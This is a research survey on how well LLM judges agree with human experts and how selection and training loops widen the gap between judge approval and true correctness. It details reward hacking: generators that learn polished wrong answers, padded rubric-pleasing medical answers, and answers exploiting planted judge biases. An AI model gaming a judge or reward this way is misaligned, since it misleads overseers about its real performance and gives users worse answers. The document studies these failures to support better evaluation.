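Li and colleagues reviewed 134 studies that used LLM judges in healthcare. Across the 13 studies they compared on percentage agreement, judges matched experts on 66 to 96 per cent of items, with a median of 83 per cent. Kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 in ten studies, and correlation ranged from 0.40 to 0.94 in 13 studies. Judges generally did better on narrow tasks with explicit rubrics than on open-ended tasks such as counselling.

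In one of the reviewed studies, a judge agreed with at least one expert on 83 per cent of items but with the majority of experts on only 51 per cent. The first standard is easy to meet because whenever experts split between accepting and rejecting, either verdict agrees with somebody. A reader who sees only "83 per cent agreement with experts" cannot tell which standard the study used. Another judge, Claude Opus 4.6, reached a kappa of 0.78 when checking medical concepts but 0.24 when checking altered versions of them. Good agreement on one set of items may therefore be weak evidence of agreement on a slightly different set, and a selection loop changes the items every round.

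The largest comparison of judges is more encouraging, but it tests an easier task. Han and colleagues had three expert annotators and 54 LLMs score 1,994 answers to questions about documents. Both the annotators and the models saw the correct answer and scored how well each response matched it. The annotators agreed with one another at an average kappa of 0.801. Of the 54 judges, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, and 27 also agreed with individual annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another, or better. This is good evidence that many models can compare an answer with a reference, but not that they can judge an answer without one.

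Reese and colleagues compared LLM judges with human labels because there was no single correct reply to use as a reference. They collected 64 chatbot replies to messages written in the voice of someone with psychosis, and two people answered seven yes-or-no questions about each reply. The two agreed at a kappa of 0.80 and settled their differences by discussion. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached a kappa of 0.75 against the settled labels, and two others reached 0.68 and 0.56. The majority vote of the three judges scored 0.74, no better than Gemini alone.

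The jury's overall figure covers questions with very different levels of agreement. Its kappa was 0.97 on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help, and 0.34 on whether it embellished the user's delusion. The second question is harder to define and arguably at least as important. Neither rater had clinical training, so their labels may differ from a psychiatrist's.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *EUDAIMONIA*, which checks chatbot replies for behaviour such as claiming to have emotions. On 90 replies, their main judge agreed with people 86.7 per cent of the time (kappa 0.71), and people agreed with one another 88.9 per cent of the time (kappa 0.76), so the judge looked about as good as a person. They then labelled 20 replies for each of nine requirements separately. On whether a reply flattered the user, people agreed with one another 90 per cent of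 the time, but three judges from different companies agreed with people only 65 to 70 per cent of the time. Twenty replies is a small sample, but all three judges fell short on the same question. Any one of them would be a weak safeguard against a generator flattering its users.

Human reviewers can disagree widely when grading German law exams. In *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), three reviewers graded each of 45 case solutions without knowing who or what had written them. The highest and lowest marks for a solution were on average 23.9 points apart on a 100-point scale. The main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, received a reference solution. Its scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the reviewers' average, and its pass-or-fail decisions had a kappa of 0.60. Overall, it was neither harsher nor more lenient than the reviewers, but its score for a typical solution was 10.8 points away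 from their average.

Nagl and colleagues also ran the alternative annotator test on six judges. On solutions that people had written, sometimes with AI help, two judges passed, each with a winning rate of 0.60. The main judge was one of them, but its confidence interval ran from 0.15 to 0.95, so its pass is far from certain. On solutions written by LLMs, its winning rate was zero. Part of the drop may be due to limited data, since there were only 15 such solutions and each of the five reviewers had graded about nine of them. But the correlation was also lower, at 0.64. The result on LLM-written solutions is more relevant to a selection loop, which judges LLM-written text, and is a good reason to draw the validation sample from the generator's own output.

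### Creative and research work

People disagree more about stories and research ideas, and the evidence on judges is less consistent. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compares an LLM's scores with people's scores for human-written stories. Of 11 dimensions, only elaboration had a Kendall's tau above 0.30. Tau for surprise was 0.01, so the LLM's ranking of stories by surprise was almost unrelated to people's.

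The largest study of research ideas, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), tested LLM judges and a range of other automatic measures against 25,139 expert ratings, and none did well. The LLM judges used the same rubric and scale as the experts, but gave almost every idea a similar, middling score. If most ideas really are middling, such a judge can have a small average error and still be useless for selection. The judges were 2025 models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, so newer ones may do better.

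Two smaller studies are more positive. *IdeaScientist* (2026) reports scores for 50 research proposals. Two human experts' scores had a correlation of 0.56, and the three best judges had correlations of 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average. The paper treats these as comparable, but an average of two people's scores is less noisy than one person's and therefore easier to correlate with. A third expert whose scores had a correlation of 0.56 with each of the first two would have a correlation of about 0.63 with their average. By that measure, the judges were slightly worse than another expert.

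*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) makes a fairer comparison by measuring the judge's agreement with individual experts against the experts' agreement with one another. Five experts read each of ten pairs of AI-written research reports and picked the better one. The judge agreed with them 68 per cent of the time, while they agreed with one another only 58 per cent of the time. Coin flips would produce 50 per cent agreement, so a judge could match these experts by doing little better than chance. With ten pairs, the judge's confidence interval runs from 54 to 80 per cent, which includes the experts' 58 per cent.

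The favourable results thus come from small samples in which the experts did not agree very well with one another. For fiction or research ideas, it seems safest to assume that a judge does not track human opinion until a sample from that task shows otherwise.

### Agreement is not correctness

On the coat problem, two hurried readers might accept candidate A, a fluent paragraph with the wrong answer of 80 euros. If the judge accepts it too, human–judge agreement is perfect.

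The alternative annotator test has the same weakness. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when labels are categories, the ideal judge under their test always returns the annotators' majority vote. A judge loses credit for giving the right answer when the majority is wrong. Omar and colleagues likewise note that biases shared by people and LLMs limit every test based on human labels.

Agreement is still useful evidence of correctness where people are usually right. In one of the datasets used by Omar and colleagues, people labelled small photographs with known contents with 94 per cent accuracy. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. On harder questions, annotators can make their labels more reliable by working out their own answer before they read the candidate's.

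The judge, too, may be unable to solve the problem, which leaves it little basis for a verdict except how convincing the solution looks. Han and colleagues cite *JudgeBench*, a 2024 benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. Many strong judges of the time did only slightly better than chance on its hard pairs in mathematics, coding and reasoning.

Giving the judge a reference text can greatly improve its agreement with people. *RAVEL* (2026) removed different parts of a judge's instructions and measured how often it preferred the same piece of writing as expert annotators. A high-quality reference made more difference than the rubric did, and improved agreement by 36 per cent on one task. Agreement measured with a reference therefore doesn't show how well the same judge will agree with people without one.

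*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that models averaged under 40 per cent for substance on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, and that another LLM's grades differed substantially from those of the human examiners. Ignorance of the law may have caused the bad grading, but legal essays are hard to grade anyway. To test more directly whether a judge grades worse when it can't do the task, one can have it solve the validation problems itself, then compare its grading error rates on the ones it got right and the ones it got wrong. This requires some problems with known answers, even if the loop will run on problems without them.

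### Tuning the judge to match the labels

If agreement is too low, the obvious remedy is to rewrite the judge's instructions. Wahi did this over six rounds with the code-quality judge, which scored 54 code directories from 1 to 5. An exact match means the judge gave the same score as the reference label.

| Round | Change to the judge's instructions | Exact matches | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
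| 1 | Original rubric | 25 of 54 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Tighter definitions, to reduce leniency | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score caps for memory leaks in backend code | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score caps for subscription leaks in frontend code | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Rationale before the score | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

Four rounds of rewriting the rubric did not improve agreement. The sixth round left the rubric alone and changed only the output order, so that the judge wrote its rationale before its score, and exact agreement rose from 42.6 to 51.9 per cent. A plausible reason is that a language model writes from left to right, so a score that comes first can't draw on the reasoning that follows it, and the model uses the rationale to justify a score it has already chosen.

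The gain is only five directories over round 5, the worst of the six, and three over the original rubric. The average error also fell, which makes a real improvement more likely. Evidence from other studies on reasoning before a verdict is mixed. Calderon and colleagues found that it made judges worse in 45 per cent of cases, and Omar and colleagues recorded slightly fewer passes with it (35.3 per cent) than with a plain prompt (37.3 per cent). Those studies compared reasoning with no reasoning, while Wahi's judge wrote a rationale either way, so their results don't directly conflict with Wahi's. If a judge is already going to write a rationale, putting it before the verdict adds no work.

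Wahi's tuning also shows why a developer should leave some labelled items out of tuning. The final prompt matched the human labels on 80 per cent of the 15 directories used for tuning, or 12 of them, but on only 51.9 per cent of all 54. If those 12 matches held in the full run, the judge matched 16 of the other 39, or 41 per cent. Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting, meaning that the prompt had come to suit the tuning items specifically.

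That is probably part of it, but the source of the labels also differed. Engineers scored the 15 tuning directories, and a model scored the other 39. Some of the mismatches may therefore be the labelling model's mistakes rather than the judge's. If the engineers had also scored about ten of those 39 directories, it would have helped separate the two explanations.

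## Why a judge's approval can rise while correctness does not

Tuning can reduce a judge's errors but rarely removes them all, and repeated selection favours outputs that benefit from the remaining errors. Zhou found that over two rounds of training on its own verdicts, a model's pass rate rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while the share of correct answers, measured with a hidden anchor, stayed at about 20 per cent.

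### How selection widens the gap

With *a* for the share of correct answers, and TPR and FPR for the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates,

pass rate = *a* × TPR + (1 − *a*) × FPR.

Subtracting *a* gives the earlier formula for the judge–truth gap:

gap = (1 − *a*) × FPR − *a* × (1 − TPR).

The gap is largest, at 1 − *a*, when the judge accepts everything. A generator that is right 20 per cent of the time can therefore have a gap of up to 80 points, and one that is right 90 per cent of the time can have a gap of up to 10. This ceiling is mostly arithmetic, since no pass rate can exceed 100 per cent, although Zhou presents it as a falsifiable prediction. Finding out how close a loop comes to the ceiling requires experiments.

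A loop tends to move towards the ceiling because some wrong answers are more convincing than others. Suppose that half of a generator's wrong answers are crude and half are polished, and that the judge accepts 40 per cent of the crude ones and 90 per cent of the polished ones. The false-positive rate is then 65 per cent. If the generator imitates the accepted answers, polished ones make up 90 out of every 130 wrong answers in the next round, and the false-positive rate rises to 75 per cent. Two more rounds take it to 82 and then 86 per cent, although the judge has not changed. With this kind of copying, each round raises the rate by the variance of the acceptance rates divided by their mean (0.0625 / 0.65, or about 0.10, in the first round). The rise stops only when the judge accepts all the generator's wrong answers at the same rate.

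The same filter also favours correct answers, as long as the judge accepts them more often than wrong ones. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call the benefit verifier gain. It is the share of accepted answers that are correct, minus the generator's accuracy:

verifier gain = (*a* × TPR / pass rate) − *a*.

Verifier gain is the increase in accuracy from keeping only the answers a judge approves. It is positive whenever the judge approves a larger share of correct answers (the true positive rate, TPR) than of incorrect ones (the false positive rate, FPR), so a mediocre judge can still help at first. But as repeated selection pushes FPR up towards TPR, the gain shrinks towards zero.

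### Training a model on its own verdicts

Zhou's main experiment used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, as both generator and judge. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions from GSM8K. It then scored its own answers from 0 to 1 without an answer key, accepting those that scored at least 0.5. DPO trained the model to favour accepted answers over rejected ones to the same question. The hidden anchor was a separate set of 1,319 test questions, on which a program compared each final number with the answer key.

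Zhou deliberately kept the generator's accuracy low by turning off its thinking mode and requiring replies in a short structured format. It got 21 per cent of the test questions right, whereas the same model got 84 per cent right on a related set when it could reason step by step. Few developers would run a model this way on school mathematics, but the restriction simulates a generator working on problems that are too hard for it, which is common in self-improvement.

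The table shows what happened per 1,000 answers, using the judge's error rates from one of the three random seeds.

| | Before training | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 209 | 202 |
| Wrong answers | 791 | 798 |
| True-positive rate | 0.964 | 0.965 |
| False-positive rate | 0.651 | 0.906 |
| Correct answers accepted | 201 | 195 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 515 | 723 |
| Pass rate | 71.6% | 91.8% |
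| Judge–truth gap | 50.7 points | 71.6 points |

The whole rise in the pass rate came from wrong answers. The seed in the table showed the mildest effect of the three. Across all three, the final pass rate averaged 93.8 per cent and the gap averaged 73.5 points, close to the ceiling of 79.1. Verifier gain fell from 7 points to 1, so by the end the judge's approval gave almost no information about whether an answer was right.

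The way DPO forms its pairs helps explain why accuracy did not improve. If the judge's error rates were the same on the training questions, and wrong answers were spread evenly across them, about 70 per cent of the pairs would contain two wrong answers. Such a pair can only teach the model which wrong answer the judge prefers. The true share was probably higher, since wrong answers tend to cluster on hard questions.

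As a control, Zhou rewarded exact matches with the answer key and kept the algorithm and data the same. Accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap changed by less than 1 point. With the judge's reward, the pass rate rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat, so the inflation came from that reward and not from DPO. However, the control also shows that this training could add little accuracy even with perfect feedback. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that approval can rise without correctness, but weaker evidence that the judge's reward prevented learning.

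The model's wrong answers became more convincing as it trained. To check whether the model had instead become a more lenient judge, Zhou had the original, untrained judge grade the wrong answers from before and after training, on a subset of 128 questions. Its false-positive rate rose from 0.65 to 0.89 for the 4-billion-parameter model, from 0.44 to 0.93 for an 8-billion-parameter version and from 0.60 to 0.89 for a 14-billion-parameter one. The wrong answers also became shorter on average, so padding does not explain the increase. They were neatly presented but had arithmetic errors. They fooled judges from other model families too, though a judge that had to commit to its own answer first rejected nearly all of them.

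That last result suggests that the judge, like the generator, had too little room to reason. The judge was told to solve each problem independently, but its instructions put the score before the explanation and limited the whole reply to 256 tokens. Wahi's code-quality judge also did worse when the score came first. So a false-positive rate of 91 per cent is not typical of a judge that can work through the problem.

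Zhou also extended the loop to five rounds, again with three seeds, but the extra rounds did not correct the error. The pass rate climbed to about 90 per cent and stayed there, while accuracy changed by 2.4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 3.5.

### Where the effect was small or absent

The ceiling predicts that an accurate generator leaves little room for a gap, and most of Zhou's other settings fit this pattern.

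| Setting | Accuracy before training | Ceiling on the gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning suppressed | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning suppressed | 42.2% | 57.8 points | 53.1 points |
| Qwen3-4B, step-by-step reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points |

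With step-by-step reasoning (chain of thought), the gap between the judge's approval and correctness was only 8.6 points, in a test with a single seed. The gap was small mainly because there were few wrong answers, since the judge still accepted 54 per cent of them after training. It could be much larger on harder problems.

On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, the judge accepted fewer answers than were correct. The ceiling explains why the gap could not be large and positive, but not why it was negative. A developer also can't learn much from a problem's reputation for difficulty. On the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, Qwen3-4B with reasoning was right 63.7 per cent of the time. Its gap before any training was 8.6 points, far below the ceiling of 36.3.

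The ceiling cannot explain why results differed between training runs of Google's Gemma-3-12B. Zhou ran five seeds, all starting from an accuracy of 24.2 per cent and a pass rate of about 65 per cent. In three runs the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points with no significant change in accuracy, and in the other two it fell slightly. All five had the same ceiling, so chance events during training must have determined in which runs the model learned to exploit the judge. A single run without exploitation is therefore poor evidence that a loop is safe. Even the two runs in which the pass rate fell ended with it 37 and 40 points above accuracy, because the judge had passed far too many answers from the start.

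Meta's Llama-3.1-8B showed a weaker effect. It was a stricter judge, accepting only 13 per cent of its own wrong answers before training.

### Best-of-N widens the gap without training

The gap between the judge's approval and correctness can grow without any change to a model's weights. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, this time with normal reasoning. The same model judged the programs, and hidden unit tests checked whether they were correct. The gap was 20 points with one program per problem and 58.8 points (95 per cent confidence interval 50.6 to 66.9) when the judge chose from 16. The share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 27 to 29 per cent.

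A larger pool gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge accepts one wrong program in ten, and its verdicts are independent, it will accept at least one of 16 wrong programs 81 per cent of the time. The judge will therefore usually accept a wrong solution to a problem that the generator cannot solve.

The judge's failure to help on the other problems is more surprising. In a separate audit of single programs by the same model, the judge accepted about 88 per cent of the correct ones and 45 per cent of the wrong ones. If it could separate programs that well within each problem, choosing among the accepted ones should have raised the true pass rate above 40 per cent. One likely reason is that the judge tended to accept programs for easy problems and reject them for hard ones. This would make its overall error rates look respectable, but best-of-N needs a judge that can tell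 apart two attempts at the same problem. The comparison is rough because the two experiments counted unusable outputs differently, but it is still a good reason to measure how well a judge separates correct programs from wrong ones within each problem.

The gap also grew on AIME-2024, a mathematics competition, where another small model chose among 16 of its own answers to each of 30 problems. The gap reached 34.8 points, though nearly a third of the outputs had no readable final answer. A larger judge reduced the gap on code to 37.8 points.

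The same limit affects loops that use tests in place of a judge. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied systems that keep sampling programs until one passes a set of unit tests. More sampling cannot lower the chance that an accepted program is wrong, so false positives cap accuracy regardless of computing power. Weaker models had higher false-positive rates on two coding benchmarks, so resampling a weak model could not match the accuracy of a sufficiently strong one. When wrong programs carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) confirms the link between accuracy and false positives on three further sets of coding problems.

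### The rise-then-fall curve

Well before LLM judges became common, researchers knew that optimising an imperfect score can backfire. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied reward models, which are language models trained on pairs of answers to predict which one a person would prefer.

Human labels would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They called its scores gold scores and treated them as correct by definition. They used the model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy models on those labels, and optimised a generator against each proxy. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score first rose and then fell.

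They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the generator's output distribution has moved from where it started. With *d* for the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed

best-of-N: gold score = *d* × (α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: gold score = *d* × (α − β log *d*).

The constant α describes the early gain and β the later damage. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at *d* = α / 2β and returns to its starting level at *d* = α / β. The divergence itself is ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.8 for N = 16 and 10.0 for N = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data generally raised the gold score and reduced the later damage.

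Random noise in the proxy explains only part of the curve. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then only 1 point better on average, because noise accounts for the other point. Selection would raise true quality half as fast as the proxy score, but would never lower it. If true quality falls, the proxy must make systematic mistakes that optimisation can exploit, or its noise must be very different from the noise assumed here.

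Accuracy stayed flat throughout Zhou's runs, so they reproduce the widening gap but not the rise and fall. The initial rise matters in practice because a developer who stops at the right time keeps a real improvement. But the proxy score is still climbing at that point, so the developer can't tell from it when to stop.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the finding to DPO and similar methods, even though they have no separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods' results well, with GPT-4's preferences used in place of the gold score.

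How far a proxy can be trusted depends on the data behind it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the real gain, which grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and *K* is the KL divergence. Once *K* passes log *M*, more optimisation brings no further real gain. The logarithm makes extra data a slow remedy, since going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log *M* and raises the limit by only about 41 per cent. The formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, although the "truth" was again a large reward model. An LLM judge that works from a prompt has no *M* to count, so the formula cannot tell its developer when to stop.

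### When self-judging works

The strongest evidence for self-judging comes from tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 7B on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 19, the player has to search for a solution such as (7 × 3) − 2 but can check it with two lines of arithmetic.

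Simonds and colleagues used GRPO to train a generator on the verdicts of a frozen copy of the same model, which judged each solution as correct or incorrect without an answer key. The judge received only the text inside the answer tags, so the generator's explanations could not influence the verdicts. They tried four prompts for the judge. Under three, the generator eventually learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted, and its real performance suffered. Under the fourth and most explicit prompt, it improved by about 20 per cent over the baseline, the same as a generator trained with a formal checker.

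This success depended on the formal checker to identify which prompts worked. All four prompts rejected nearly all wrong answers early in training, and the checker later showed that three had failed. A developer without a checker would have seen the judge's reward rise and could easily have kept one of those three.

A judge that makes mistakes can still be useful. On simple integration problems, the same model accepted about 10 per cent of incorrect answers and rejected about 10 per cent of correct ones, and the generator kept improving. The generator's initial accuracy was 54 per cent, excluding formatting errors. If both error rates were exactly 10 per cent, about 91 per cent of the accepted answers would have been correct, compared with 28 per cent at the start of Zhou's main experiment. That difference probably explains much of why one generator learned and the other did not. The judge's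 false-positive rate still rose gradually during training.

Simonds and colleagues then also had the model write its own practice problems. It reached 43 per cent on the qualifying exam of the MIT Integration Bee, an 8 per cent improvement over its starting point, before levelling off. They note that this beat GPT-4o's 42 per cent, but the exam has only 20 problems, so a one-point lead means little. More impressively, a stronger 7-billion-parameter generator rose from 50 to 67 per cent with GPT-4o as its judge, even though GPT-4o would have scored only 42. A judge evidently does not need to be better than the generator at solving the problems if it can check the solutions.

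### Which tasks are easier to check than to solve

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measure this advantage in *Mind the Gap* as the generation–verification gap, which is how much average quality improves when a model's own verdicts filter or reweight its outputs. A large generation–verification gap is desirable, and it is different from the judge–truth gap.

On four-by-four Sudoku, Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8 per cent of the puzzles, and filtering its attempts raised this by 17 points. Smaller models in the same family gained almost nothing, although checking a Sudoku grid is simple in principle. On trivia questions the gain was below 1 point for models of every size, including one that answered 41 per cent of them correctly. A model that lacks the relevant fact usually has little basis for checking an answer.

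The gains also ran out quickly. When Song and colleagues repeated the process on GSM8K with Qwen-1.5 models, the generation–verification gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. By then, the models were more likely to be right on a single attempt but less likely to find the right answer at least once in many attempts. The filter had apparently removed some rare correct answers along with the mistakes.

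Lu and colleagues found a similar division between tasks in a study of 37 models on nine benchmarks. Judging helped most with mathematics, logic puzzles and Sudoku. It helped less with factual questions and with matrix multiplication, where the judge must repeat most of the work. Models gained least when they judged their own answers and more when the judge came from a different model family.

Stronger models did not gain more from judging themselves. One likely reason is that they already check their work as they go, so a second look by the same model adds little. Qwen3 used phrases such as "let me check" in 96 per cent of its solutions, while the older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families did so in 1 to 2 per cent. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) also reports that training a model to solve problems did not improve its ability to check its own solutions,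 though training it to check them did improve its solving. In a loop that trains only the generator's answers, the judge may therefore not improve along with the generator.

Facts are a partial exception to the rule that a model can check only what it knows. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. This doesn't necessarily contradict the trivia result, because the experimenters supplied the candidate answers. In a self-improvement loop, the judge can select a right answer only if the generator produces one at least occasionally.

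In the same experiments, Davidson and colleagues trained the models on a changed version of a fact. The models then gave the new answer but, as judges, accepted both the new answer and the old one. A judge with updated knowledge may therefore still produce false positives by approving outdated claims.

Davidson and colleagues treat aesthetic judgement as a separate case. A reader can recognise great prose without being able to write it, and a language model can prefer a stronger model's outputs to its own. Self-judging might therefore improve stories as well as Sudoku solutions. But stories have no answer key, so nobody can calculate the gap between the judge's scores and true quality. A rising score could mean that the writing has improved or that the model has become better at exploiting the judge.

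## How gaming appears in open-ended work

Without an answer key, researchers can look for gaming by grading the outputs with stronger judges that were not used in training. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) did this for open-ended medical and science questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. A weak judge's score kept rising after the stronger judges' scores had levelled off. Even a strong judge rewarded answers that seemed worse overall, because the rubric left out much of what makes an answer good.

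### A weak training judge and a strong one

The generator was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained with GRPO. Each question came with its own rubric, and a training judge marked every criterion as met or unmet. The four main runs covered each combination of two subjects and two judges, with all other settings the same. A reference panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers with the same rubrics but had no influence on training.

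Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues compared several candidate judges with the panel's majority vote and picked a weak one and a strong one.

| | GPT-4o-mini (weak) | GPT-OSS-120B (strong) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Share of all criteria wrongly marked as met, medicine | 10.3% | 4.8% |
| Share of all criteria wrongly marked as met, science | 19.8% | 5.5% |

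The weak judge is much cheaper to run, which is one reason developers still use judges like it.

Under the weak judge, the training reward rose almost to the end of each run. In medicine, the panel's reward for the same generator rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. In science, it rose from 0.30 to 0.36 and then levelled off. By the end of the medical run, all three panel judges rejected about 65 per cent of the criteria that the weak judge had newly credited. Under the strong judge, the training reward and the panel's reward stayed close throughout. Larger generators, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, received higher rewards from the panel but exploited the weak judge at a similar rate.

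The same split appeared on an outside test, HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. GPT-4.1 graded the generator's answers to 1,000 of them. With training against the weak judge, the score rose from 21.4 per cent to a peak of 29.3 at step 200, then fell to 27.7 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this as losing 25 per cent of the gain, but their scores give about 19 per cent. With training against the strong judge, the score reached 31.9 at step 350 and was still 31.6 at step 450. Training against the weak judge therefore improved the generator, but the steps after 200, more than half of the run, were wasted or harmful. Each setting had only one training run, so the position of the peak may be partly chance.

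The panel also makes mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues checked all the judges against medical and science experts using macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria. The panel members scored between 79 and 81 out of 100, the strong training judge scored 80, and the weak one scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The weak judge was only a few points behind on these answers, which GPT-4 wrote, and that small gap was a poor guide to how far its scores would diverge from the panel's once a generator had trained against it.

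### Three errors that give too much credit

Across the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which a training judge marked a criterion as met but all three panel judges marked it as unmet. They had GPT-5.4 write one sentence giving the reason for each mistake, and the reasons fell into three groups of similar size. The examples below are invented and concern an answer about a sprained ankle.

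| Error | Share of cases | Criterion | Relevant part of the answer | Why the criterion is unmet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly met compound criterion | 36.0% | Advises raising the ankle and explains why | "Keep your ankle raised." | It gives no reason |
| Unstated content credited as stated | 34.6% | States that the ankle may be broken if the patient can't stand on it | "If you can't stand on it, get an X-ray." | It never mentions a break, though a reader could infer one |
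| Topical matching | 29.4% | Says to apply ice for no more than 20 minutes at a time | "Ice is an important part of early treatment." | It gives no time limit |

The second answer would serve the patient well enough, so not every error of this kind rewards a bad answer. The other two are more worrying in a selection loop. If a judge gives full credit for half of a requirement, supplying the other half doesn't raise the generator's score, and the generator can use the space to touch on another topic.

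The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were almost the same for both judges and barely changed during training. Training produced more answers that benefited from mistakes the judge was already making, so the generator did not need to find an unusual trick.

### When the judge is right and the rubric is wrong

To distinguish faults in the judge from faults in the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the generator at the end of the strong-judge medical run with the base model, the same generator before training. The three panel models compared the two models' answers to 500 questions, once with the rubric and once without it. They preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4 per cent when they did not.

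The panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what changed.

| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. A more accurate judge would not have solved this problem, because the panel also preferred the longer answers when it applied the rubric. Better judging did limit the loss of quality, though. GPT-5.4's ratings of overall quality in medicine fell by 0.95 points under the strong judge and by 2.26 under the weak one.

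The likely cause is that the rubrics gave 90.2 per cent of their weight to criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, and only 8.6 per cent to criteria that require the answer to avoid something, such as a false statement. A rubric writer can easily list ten facts that an answer about a sprained ankle should contain, but can't list every false or irrelevant thing it might add. Over training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent.

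This explanation fits the data, but the evidence for it is correlational. Among answers to the same question, those that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). The share of claims that were false was nearly uncorrelated with the number of criteria met (−0.01), so the extra errors seem to come from making more claims overall. A direct test would be to retrain the same generator on rubrics with more penalties and see whether quality holds up. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this test but did not run it.

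The figure of 78.4 per cent may also be too high. The judges' "rubric-free" instructions still listed five qualities to rate, penalised padding, and required a long list with several errors to score below a shorter, accurate answer. The two models differed in much this way, so more neutral instructions might have produced a smaller majority. No people compared the whole answers, and some patients might like the longer ones, though the fall in factual correctness is harder to attribute to taste.

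Leaving out ties, the judges without a rubric preferred the base model on 57 per cent of HealthBench questions, compared with 82 per cent of the original ones. A likely reason for the weaker preference is that the answers to HealthBench questions grew by a factor of only 1.7. Mahmoud and colleagues link the weaker HealthBench results to its more balanced rubrics, but those can't explain this difference, because the generator never trained on them and these judges never saw them. Even HealthBench's rubrics give 76.1 per cent of their weight to presence, so a rise in HealthBench scores is weak evidence that the answers became better overall.

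A developer can try to fix this by repairing faulty criteria before training, as *RubricArmor* (2026) does, or by hiding a random part of the rubric at each training step, a method called Rubric Dropout.

### Planting a known bias

Natural judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a generator has exploited. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by adding one bias at a time. A judge scored each answer against a rubric, and a second judge added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature. The four features were certain words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself, and a fixed format. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each bonus on two tasks, instruction following and health advice, and tracked the score without the bonus as a measure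 of quality.

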